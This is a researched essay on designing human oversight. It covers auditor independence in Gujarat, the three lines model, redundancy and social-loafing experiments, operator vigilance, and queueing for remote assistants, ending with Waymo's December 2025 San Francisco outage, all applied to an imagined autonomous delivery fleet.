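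Under the old rules, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors put 93% of plants within the limit, while back-checks at the same plants found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at plants that were not their customers.

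About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at control plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because a few extremely dirty control plants account for some of it, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those slightly above it had less to fear from an honest report.

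Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have done much without the back-checks, because auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately.

### What a delivery company can copy from Gujarat

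The most useful finding for a company is that the same audit firms in Gujarat behaved differently depending on who chose and paid them, even though their auditors had professional qualifications and could lose their licences. A board that appoints an honest safety officer but lets the delivery director set the officer's salary is relying on character alone, without even those safeguards.

Back-checks would be easy to adopt. An outside engineer could re-inspect, without warning, a random fifth of the vans the officer has passed. Paying the officer for each violation would give them a reason to look for whatever is easiest to count. The Gujarat accuracy bonus avoided this problem because it went to auditors whose findings agreed with the back-check, however much or little pollution they found.

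However, back-checks work only for things that two people can measure separately, such as by testing a camera or sampling waste water. Whether ten vans are too many for one operator is a matter of judgement, and if two people disagree, the board has no laboratory result to settle it. An accuracy bonus could therefore still draw the officer's attention away from such judgements.

Gujarat's regulator did not profit from the plants' output, but the board of a delivery company earns money from parcels. An officer whom the board appoints and pays is therefore independent of the supervisor, though not of the company. Outsiders could reduce this dependence. For example, a regulator could require the company to report any dismissal of its safety officer and the reasons for it. The Gujarat results also suggest that honest reports change little unless someone acts on them. The auditors had no authority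 to stop operations, and the plants that reduced their pollution were those with the most to fear from the regulator.

Random assignment is the hardest part to copy. A pollution auditor spends about a day at a plant on each visit and doesn't need to know it beforehand, but a safety officer needs months to learn how the vans behave and how the control room works. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who might need assignments of several years because they have to learn a client's books.

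### The three lines model

Many companies organise their internal checkers according to the *three lines model*. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the model and proposes it for AI companies. The first line provides the product and manages the risks of doing so. The second line provides expert help with those risks, but also monitors and challenges the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

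Suppose a van has a dead camera. The shift supervisor and operators, as the first line, have to notice it and either repair it or ask for a waiver. The safety officer, as the second line, decides on the request, perhaps after noticing that such requests have doubled since the summer. Months later, an internal auditor compares the vans' logs with the waivers to see whether the supervisor reported every dead camera and whether the officer ever refused a request.

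In this model, only the auditor is outside management. The supervisor and the safety officer may both work for a chief executive who wants the vans on the road, and an objection could go no further. Schuett recommends that a company's chief risk officer report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. A safety officer also needs to report to both. The second line's role in the model is only to challenge, so the company has to grant stop authority separately.

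The model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Critics often object that it gives a false sense of security. Schuett quotes two who write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". As with any divided authority, the first line may then feel less responsible. Holding the supervisor responsible for the state of the vans settles who is formally accountable, but will not necessarily make the supervisor feel responsible at the end of a long shift.

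Other critics complain that second-line staff sit too close to the profit-makers and adopt their attitude to risk. They also say these staff often lack the expertise to challenge the first line, and may not realise that they see only what it chooses to show them. Moving the safety officer to another building might help with the first problem, but it would make the other two worse.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. There is weak evidence that internal audit alone does. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but an audit can reassure managers without making anything safer.

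### Woods's four requirements

After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, US congressional staff asked David Woods, a safety researcher, how to design a safety organisation that could resist pressure to produce, which NASA's had failed to do. Woods (2012) answers in *How to design a safety organization*, a chapter first published in 2006, that such an organisation must be independent, involved, informed and informative.

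An independent safety organisation challenges senior managers' assumptions about risk. Woods wants it to have its own funding, and leaders chosen by and accountable to someone outside the normal chain of command. To be involved, it must take part in everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting waivers and judging whether an operation is ready to start. It is informed if it actively finds out how people really do the work, which may differ from the procedures. It is informative if managers can use its findings to see which dangers they have underestimated and what to fix first.

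Woods says that these requirements conflict. An officer who joins the morning planning meeting hears about the van that braked late yesterday. But the officer also gets to know the supervisor and helps to shape the plan, and may then find it harder to condemn it at noon. If the officer stays away, managers can easily leave them counting trivial incidents, with no part in the real decisions. Giving the officer a senior position does not solve this, and Woods warns that it can make a safety organisation more remote from operations. There is a similar trade-off in IEEE 1012, which recognises an arrangement where checkers work alongside developers. This gives developers quick feedback but somewhat reduces the checkers' technical independence.

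Woods calls the resulting dilemma "cold water and an empty gun". The safety organisation pours cold water on production by raising doubts, but has nothing to offer when managers ask how to remove the danger and still meet their targets. Over time, managers stop inviting it. Woods proposes giving it substantial resources of its own to spend on solutions. A safety officer who thinks ten vans are too many could then pay for an extra operator during fog, instead of only telling the supervisor to send out fewer vans.

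This is expert advice drawn from accident investigations and research on decision-making, and nobody has tested it as Duflo and colleagues tested their audit rules. The advice and the audit rules fit together quite well. The Gujarat results suggest that the people under review should not control the officer's pay or job, and an officer protected in this way can still spend every morning in the control room. Waivers are harder, because granting them involves the officer in the way Woods recommends but takes away some independence. The internal auditor is better placed to judge whether the officer grants too many.

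Woods also observes that companies most need to put resources into safety when they have the least to spare. For a delivery company, that is likely to be December, when the vans are busiest and an afternoon of brake tests makes hundreds of parcels late. If the board sets the safety officer's budget and test days in the spring, the supervisor will find it harder to take them away in December.

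## Does a second person catch what the first one misses?

Organisations often guard against one person's mistakes by having a second person do the same check. Two radiologists read the same mammogram, two nurses work out the same dose, and two pilots watch the same autopilot. Researchers call this *human redundancy*. How much it should help is easy to calculate, but people who know that someone else is checking may check less carefully.

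Two checkers who each catch 70% of faults would together catch 91% if their misses were unrelated, because both would miss only 9% of the faults (30% × 30%). A third such checker would raise the figure to 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives these theoretical figures and adds that people doing the same job can rarely be considered completely independent.

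A slightly longer formula allows for misses that are related:

share of faults that both miss = q² + r·q(1−q)

Here q is the share of faults each person misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both people always miss the same faults. The second term is the covariance, which Ghanem also uses to describe software builders and checkers with the same blind spots. With q = 0.3 and r = 0.5, both people miss 0.09 + 0.105 = 19.5% of faults. Together they catch 80.5%, compared with 91% if their misses were unrelated, so the correlation halves the benefit of adding the second person.

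Correlation matters even more when each checker is very reliable. If each misses one fault in 1,000 and their misses are unrelated, both miss one in a million. In the formula, a correlation of only 0.1 raises that rate to about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. *Reasoning about the Reliability*, a paper on safety-critical systems, warns against making the one-in-a-million claim for two separately built software channels.

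Having a partner may also make each person less careful, which raises q, each person's chance of missing a problem. If their misses are independent, two people still do better than one person who catches 70% of problems, as long as each catches more than about 45%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, each must catch more than about 58%.

### Two people watching the same automation

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined them. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have spent years testing whether the same thing happens in a simulated control room for a chemical plant.

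In 2007 Domeinski and colleagues found that participants checked an automated system less often when they believed a crewmate was checking it too. But participants working alone had checked so much that a pair could hardly do better. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, therefore compared the joint work of pairs with the work of individuals. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, did three tasks at once for 48 minutes. They calculated orders for chemicals, opened and closed coolant valves, and monitored a system that made 144 diagnoses of the plant's reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings, starting within five seconds.

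Some participants did everything alone. The others shared the monitoring with a partner at the next workstation, and knew that the researchers would evaluate only the pair's joint result. People working alone fully checked 112.3 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner each checked 84.6, a quarter fewer. Together, the two partners fully checked an average of 125.0 different diagnoses. That is about 13 more than one person checked alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

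If both partners had checked as often as the people working alone, and had independently chosen which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore seems to have reduced the pairs' expected gain by roughly half. It also grew during the session, as people with a partner checked slightly less over time and people working alone checked slightly more. The automation never made a mistake, so the experiment measured only how often people checked, not whether they would have noticed a fault.

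Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two similar experiments that included automation failures. Participants who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, and even the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Another group worked in pairs but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone, and these pairs found more failures than individuals. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had already found with 46 participants that the prospect of individual tracking and feedback reduced loafing.

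The Berlin experiments came after two studies in simulated cockpits, by Skitka and colleagues in 2000 and Mosier and colleagues in 2001. Both looked for errors of *omission*, in which people miss a problem because the automation does not report it, and errors of *commission*, in which they follow a wrong instruction from it. Two-person crews did no better than individuals in either study. Skitka and colleagues tested students, but Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation. Neither study measured how hard people were checking, so it is unclear whether the crews loafed or both members believed the same wrong display.

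### Checking one after the other

When people check in sequence, the organisation can choose whether the second person sees the first person's verdict. The check is *blinded* if the second person doesn't see it. Cymek's two 2024 experiments tested both versions with a task that resembled reading mammograms.

In the blinded experiment, 60 people searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in only 32 of them, and had to ignore the letter F. The images started out blurred, and participants sharpened a small area at a time with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image they had searched and for how long. A coloured frame encouraged them to spend no more than about nine seconds on each image. Some participants worked alone, and the rest believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, although none of them had a partner. Cymek combined the results afterwards.

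Neither the first nor the second inspectors slacked off. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%. If each member of a pair had found 40% and their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 64%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 over the whole session compared with 1.6 for one person.

In this task, the inspectors' misses seem to have been almost unrelated, probably because spotting a faint letter under time pressure is partly luck. Two operators may be more likely to miss the same real hazard, because something like a pale trailer against a bright sky is hard for both of them to see.

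In Cymek's second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first 240 images. In the last 80, nine targets had no marks, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone.

Search time differed significantly only between first and second inspectors. Second inspectors did not search significantly less than people working alone, so this does not meet the definition of social loafing. First inspectors may have worked harder because they knew a colleague would see their marks, which could explain part of the gap. In the last 80 images, pairs found 67% of the targets and people working alone found 36%. Pairs in the blinded experiment had found 70% on the same images, so showing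 the first inspector's verdict made little difference to the joint result.

Loafing was a bigger problem in Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiment than in the 2024 one. Participants in 2022 checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who saw the verdicts of a very reliable partner checked much less than people working alone and missed more defects. Those who could not see the verdicts did not loaf. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both versions. Cymek suggests that a heavy workload may make people more willing to leave a check to someone else, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

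How well the second person checks also depends on how good the first appears to be. In a 1997 study of people checking documents for errors, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Seeing a partner's work may influence the second person more than the partner's reputation does. In a simulated ultrasonic inspection of a copper part, researchers told some second inspectors that their partner was highly experienced. The partner found only 66% of the flaws, and these inspectors did no worse than those told nothing about their partner.

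### When the first inspector is a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot arm called Panda. Forty-two students spent about 90 minutes searching 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. Half of them, or slightly fewer, received boards on which Panda appeared to have marked the defects. The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had prepared the marks. These covered every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then left out five.

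People working with Panda found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups searched for about as long, uncovered nearly the same area and said they had made a strong effort. The researchers suspect that people working with the robot paid less attention to what they were looking at. This might be social loafing or *automation complacency*, which is reduced checking by people who have come to rely on an automated system. The experiment cannot distinguish the two because it had no group with an equally reliable human partner.

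The second check was still valuable. Panda marked 91 of the 96 defects, and a person who kept those marks and found another 3.3 would bring the total to about 98%, compared with about 80% for people working alone. The loss of attention would matter most if the robot tended to miss the most dangerous defects, or if a company relied on the human inspector to catch all of them.

### What an hour with students can't settle

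The participants in the 2016, 2023 and 2024 experiments were between 20 and 40 years old, mostly students, and worked for about an hour or an hour and a half. They knew they were being studied, which tends to make people more careful. Loafing on the job could therefore be worse, especially over long shifts, when attention declines for other reasons too. Onnasch said in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* that the loss of motivation tends to be much greater in long, routine shifts with little feedback, and Cymek called for tests with skilled workers in their normal jobs.

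But laboratory conditions may also have made pairs seem less effective than they are. The 2016 participants sat behind partitions and could not talk, so neither could direct the other's attention to a particular van. Experienced colleagues learn what each other tends to overlook, and an operator who could lose a licence or injure someone has more reason to check than a volunteer earning course credits.

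The samples were also small. Cymek sized the blinded experiment to detect large differences between groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest amount of loafing. The experiments show that people sometimes check less when they have a partner, but the 25% figure isn't a reliable forecast for a company's own control room.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. A classic study, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. The error rate was 29% lower with two checkers, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the researchers doubted that it mattered much to patients.

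Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*). The nurses nearly always did the double-checks that the rules required, but rarely did them independently. Most checks were *primed*, meaning that the second nurse had information from the first that could influence the check, such as hearing the dose read out. Primed checks were no better than a single nurse's check at reducing the number or seriousness of errors.

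Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. If double-checks everywhere took that long and prevented as many errors as in the classic study, hospitals would spend about 124 hours on them for each error avoided. This estimate is rough because it combines data from different hospitals and decades. That much time might be justified for a drug that can kill in a small overdose, but probably not for a mild painkiller.

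Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to. Perhaps nurses check more carefully when they have chosen to do it. But nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general, and an observational study cannot easily separate these explanations.

Reviews of the wider research have not settled the question. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, most of them observational and only three of good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, still consider the evidence insufficient.

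Zhao and colleagues also reviewed why nurses skip the checks. The reasons include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and having no second nurse available. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. Loafing is therefore only part of the problem, and telling nurses to try harder won't help when there is no second nurse to do the check.

Two radiologists often read the same mammogram, and the results are mixed here too. Some of the studies that Cymek cites found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, while others found no difference or more false alarms. A comparison of blinded and unblinded reading found that detection was marginally better when the second radiologist could not see the first's diagnosis, but false alarms were slightly more common.

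### How adding people can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which explains three ways adding backups can make an organisation less safe.

Backups may fail from a shared cause, or one backup may destroy the others. Sagan uses the example of aircraft engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines too, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose each engine fails on 1% of flights, which is unrealistically often. An aircraft with one engine then loses all power on 1% of flights. A second engine reduces this to about 0.8%, but a third raises it to 1.2%, because there are now three engines that could disable the others. Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

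Similarly, each additional guard might be working for the attackers. In the imagined delivery company, each additional operator who can send commands could send a wrong one to all 100 vans. The danger is smaller if the extra person can only stop the vans, although stopping on a level crossing can also be hazardous.

Sagan's next concern is shirking, since people, unlike engines, know they have backups. His model starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that no public data exist on the size of this effect. In Bunn's alternatives, each additional guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job, assuming their failures are otherwise independent.

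| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even in Sagan's version, two guards do better than one. The models differ mainly in their results for larger groups, and it is hard to believe that six guards would achieve nothing. In the 2016 experiment, having one partner reduced checking by about 25%, a larger drop than any of these models includes for a second person. If each guard's effectiveness fell by a quarter, from 75% to about 56%, two guards would still succeed 81% of the time, provided that their failures were unrelated.

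Bunn also points out that a larger group can make each member more effective. Guards may run away if they expect attackers to outnumber them, and are more likely to fight if they think they can win. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage. Bunn suggests measuring these effects in mock attacks, which nuclear sites already stage with a sophisticated form of laser tag.

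After a real failure, it is not always clear why reviewers missed the mistake. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. The design researcher Don Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspects that each reviewer was less thorough because there were so many. But the reviewers may also have relied on the same drawings or assumptions, in which case a smaller group could have missed the mistake too.

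The last of Sagan's mechanisms is *overcompensation*, or taking more risk because a backup exists. After a law required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, some parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet, and child poisonings rose. Sagan applies the idea to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened both the main rubber seal and its backup in a booster rocket. Engineers had worried about the main seal, but managers at the booster's manufacturer stopped supporting a launch delay after a NASA official reminded them of the backup.

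Other explanations of the *Challenger* decision emphasise pressure to launch, or NASA's gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal. They are compatible with Sagan's, since managers under pressure would have been glad to hear about a backup.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the three mechanisms in a growing guard force. Shared failures, modeled as infiltrators among the guards, eventually reduced security. Shirking wasted effort and made this worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a shared failure. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions rather than how real guards behave.

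### Making a second check worth having

When a remote assistant has to judge whether the vehicle ahead of a van is a school bus with its lights flashing, the delivery company could send the question to two assistants and hide each one's answer from the other. The van would stay still unless both said it was safe to go. Hiding the answers prevents the second assistant from merely agreeing with the first, and is most useful when assistants are busy and usually right, the conditions in which Cymek and Manzey found the most loafing.

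Hiding the assistants' answers from each other does not help if both see the same blurred picture. The company could make them less likely to share a mistake by showing one of them a different camera view or asking that person a different question, such as "what is the vehicle ahead doing?" This would take longer and leave more vans waiting unnecessarily, so it makes sense only for questions where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

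Operators should also know that the company can see what each of them has checked. In the Berlin experiments, expecting individual feedback was enough to reduce loafing, so this is one of the simpler remedies. But the company has to choose the right measure. People working with the robot spent as much time on the circuit boards as people working alone and still missed more defects, so a record of minutes or mouse clicks could look good even while attention was falling.

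A better measure would be how many planted faults each operator finds. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, partly to keep screeners used to finding something. The company could mix recorded hazards into the operators' video, as long as the software ensures that responding to a recording doesn't brake a real van. Operators would also see that their partners miss things, so a second look is worthwhile. But if the company punishes every miss, operators will probably brake for things that aren't hazards.

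Giving two people different tasks helps keep them from missing the same things and from loafing, which people tend to do more when their work only duplicates someone else's. One operator could watch the road on video while another watches for late braking in the vans' data. Uber divided the work similarly in its self-driving test cars, with one person watching the road and another the computer, before it cut the crew to one. A complete split would leave nobody to back up either operator, so their tasks should overlap on the most dangerous events, such as a person stepping into the road.

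The company also has to avoid using the extra safety to increase output. If it adds a second operator and then doubles the number of vans each pair watches, or runs them in thicker fog, it may end up with more risk than before. It would be safer to keep the old limits until tests with planted faults show how much the pairs catch.

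## When can remote staff no longer intervene in time?

An operator in the delivery company's control room is allowed to brake any of ten vans without asking anyone. This authority is useful only if there is enough time for the operator to notice the hazard, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and for the van to respond. A second operator may notice something the first one missed, but the remaining steps take just as long.

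Suppose a van is travelling at 30 km/h when a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead. The times below are illustrative guesses for an alert operator who is already looking at the right screen.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 0.25 seconds |
| Operator notices the child and understands the danger | 1 second |
| Operator decides to brake and presses the button | 0.5 seconds |
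| Command reaches the van | 0.25 seconds |
| Van brakes to a halt | 1.4 seconds |

The van covers about 17 metres before it starts to brake and another 6 metres while braking, so it stops just short of the child. The operator has about 0.3 seconds to spare. An operator who checks ten screens for one second each in turn will usually be looking at another van when the child appears, and will take four or five seconds on average to return to the right one.

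Even these guesses may be optimistic. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take back control of an automated car. Those drivers were at the wheel, and many had an alarm to prompt them. More complicated emergencies take much longer to understand. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that people can need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis.

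Companies therefore rely on the software to avoid collisions. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo likewise told him that remote assistance is not meant for real-time collision avoidance. This division of work is sensible and leaves remote staff with slower problems, such as a flooded street or a blocked lane. But a vehicle that stops to wait for an answer is safe only if it isn't in anyone's way.

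Much of the public argument concerns *latency*, the delay in the data link. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, lists typical one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds at the companies that gave figures. Waymo's was about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. A van at 30 km/h travels about two metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters if someone is steering it remotely. If the van is stopped at a junction waiting for an answer, the wait for a free assistant probably matters far more than latency.

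### Watching for something that rarely happens

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments he had run for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. Participants watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Most of the decline in *vigilance*, or sustained attention, had happened by the second half-hour, so a break every two hours would have done little to prevent it.

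People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked participants to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A van's software might make a dangerous mistake only once in many thousands of junctions, so an operator could watch for weeks without a reason to brake.

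Automation complacency also makes timely intervention harder. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had participants steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. Participants caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the faults.

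These were laboratory tasks, and real street video may hold attention better than a clock hand. The last result is encouraging because it suggests complacency depends heavily on what else people have to do. But an operator watching one of ten vans always has nine others to look at. In 2018, the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had only one vehicle to watch, yet was looking away before the car killed a pedestrian.

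Johnsen and Park cite two earlier observations about such jobs. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that more automation means operators need more training, since they must handle the rare cases that the machine cannot. Peter Hancock added in 2021 that watching an autonomous system is monotonous, yet a crisis demands a quick and skilled response. Remote assistants avoid part of this problem because the vehicle alerts them, but they can still tire. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Markey that it gives its assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora told him that its assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

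### How many machines can one person manage?

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of machines one person can manage, which they call *fan-out*:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person then needs to deal with it. If each van runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, an operator can deal with nine other vans before returning to the first. The operator can therefore handle ten vans, a number called the *fan-out*.

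The number of vehicles one person can serve depends heavily on what that person does. Someone who only answers occasional questions can serve many more than someone who drives remotely. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated people driving trucks remotely, which made interactions long. The simulated company needed 0.6 remote drivers per truck to almost eliminate delays, or 0.5 if it accepted an average wait of up to 20 minutes.

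Fan-out is best treated as an upper limit, because the formula assumes that vans need attention one at a time and at convenient intervals. It also omits the time an operator needs to understand the situation after switching vans. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included such delays for people managing several drones and found that the delays could reduce the estimated number by as much as two-thirds. Neglect time can also change during a shift, so an operator who can manage ten vans on a clear morning may have far too many if fog sets in.

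### Forty vans and one assistant

Suppose 40 vans each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes one minute on average. One assistant is then busy for 40 minutes in every hour, or two-thirds of the time, which sounds comfortable. But requests do not arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random, and most are short but a few are long, *queueing theory*, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives this result:

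average wait = average request length × (busy share ÷ idle share) = 1 minute × (⅔ ÷ ⅓) = 2 minutes

About one request in eight waits more than five minutes. With 50 vans, the assistant is busy five-sixths of the time and the average wait rises to five minutes. The fan-out formula would allow 60 vans, since each runs for 59 minutes between one-minute requests. With 60 vans, the assistant has no spare time, so the queue has little chance to clear after a cluster of requests.

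The company can reduce waiting by *pooling* its assistants, so that any free assistant takes the next request from any van. The ratio is 40 vans per assistant throughout the table.

| Vans | Assistants in one pool | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 80 | 2 | 48 seconds |
| 200 | 5 | 12 seconds |
| 800 | 20 | Under 1 second |

Pooling works because when one van needs help, most of the others usually don't. A large company can therefore answer quickly with the same number of vans per assistant that would leave a small company's vans waiting. In the imagined fleet of 100 vans and two assistants, a van would wait about 2.3 minutes at this rate of requests. A third assistant would reduce that to about 13 seconds.

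Pooling assistants has no advantage when one event makes all the vans request help at once. If 200 vans each need a minute of help, five assistants take 40 minutes to answer them all, the same time one assistant would take with 40 vans. A pool that covers several cities can still help if the event affects only one of them, but the event may still be large compared with the whole pool.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considers an extreme case in which every vehicle in the United States drives itself and needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. Working in shifts, 19,072 remote operators could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, so a single event there could produce more than seven requests for every remote operator in the country. The 397-hour figure comes from how often Waymo's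 test cars disengaged their automation in California in 2018, which may differ greatly from how often a driverless car asks for help. Even if the true staffing need were several times higher, though, an event in Boston could still produce more requests than there are operators nationwide.

A single vehicle can also cause simultaneous requests. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model a system in which one uncertain vehicle sends many possible future scenarios to different assistants at once. They conclude that these batches strongly affect waiting, although remote support still needs far fewer people than a safety driver in every car. They add that vehicles travelling close together could create "batches of batches".

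### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, an outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog. Some of the cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

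Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals were out by noon, without notable trouble for the cars. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

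Adding a few assistants might not have been enough. If all 829 cars had asked for a minute of help at the same time, 70 assistants with no other work would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them. Many of the cars would then have reached another dark signal and asked again.

Waymo's managers also had to notice the surge, understand it, decide to suspend service and get the cars off the road. The first three steps took most of an hour. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have stopped the service earlier. Stopping a fleet takes longer when the cars are already stuck. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first.

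According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, including one that lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports of trouble were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. Data on how long each stop lasted would help, but Waymo has not published it.

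Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, which should help managers notice a surge sooner. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. This addresses the cause of the queue but removes some human checks, so someone independent of the service should test whether the cars are good enough at crossing dark junctions without those checks.

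### What staffing ratios have companies disclosed?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant (Waymo, 2026). Not every vehicle is on the road at once, but the 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police, so fewer are available for ordinary questions. In China, Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for one assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of that year.

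None of the other six American companies that replied to Markey gave a headcount or a ratio, and Waymo treated its exact operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential in its letter. All seven also refused to reveal how often assistants help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether 43 vehicles per assistant is cautious or reckless. If each vehicle needed one minute of help an hour, a pool of 70 assistants would answer almost immediately on a normal day. At two minutes an hour, the same pool could not keep up.

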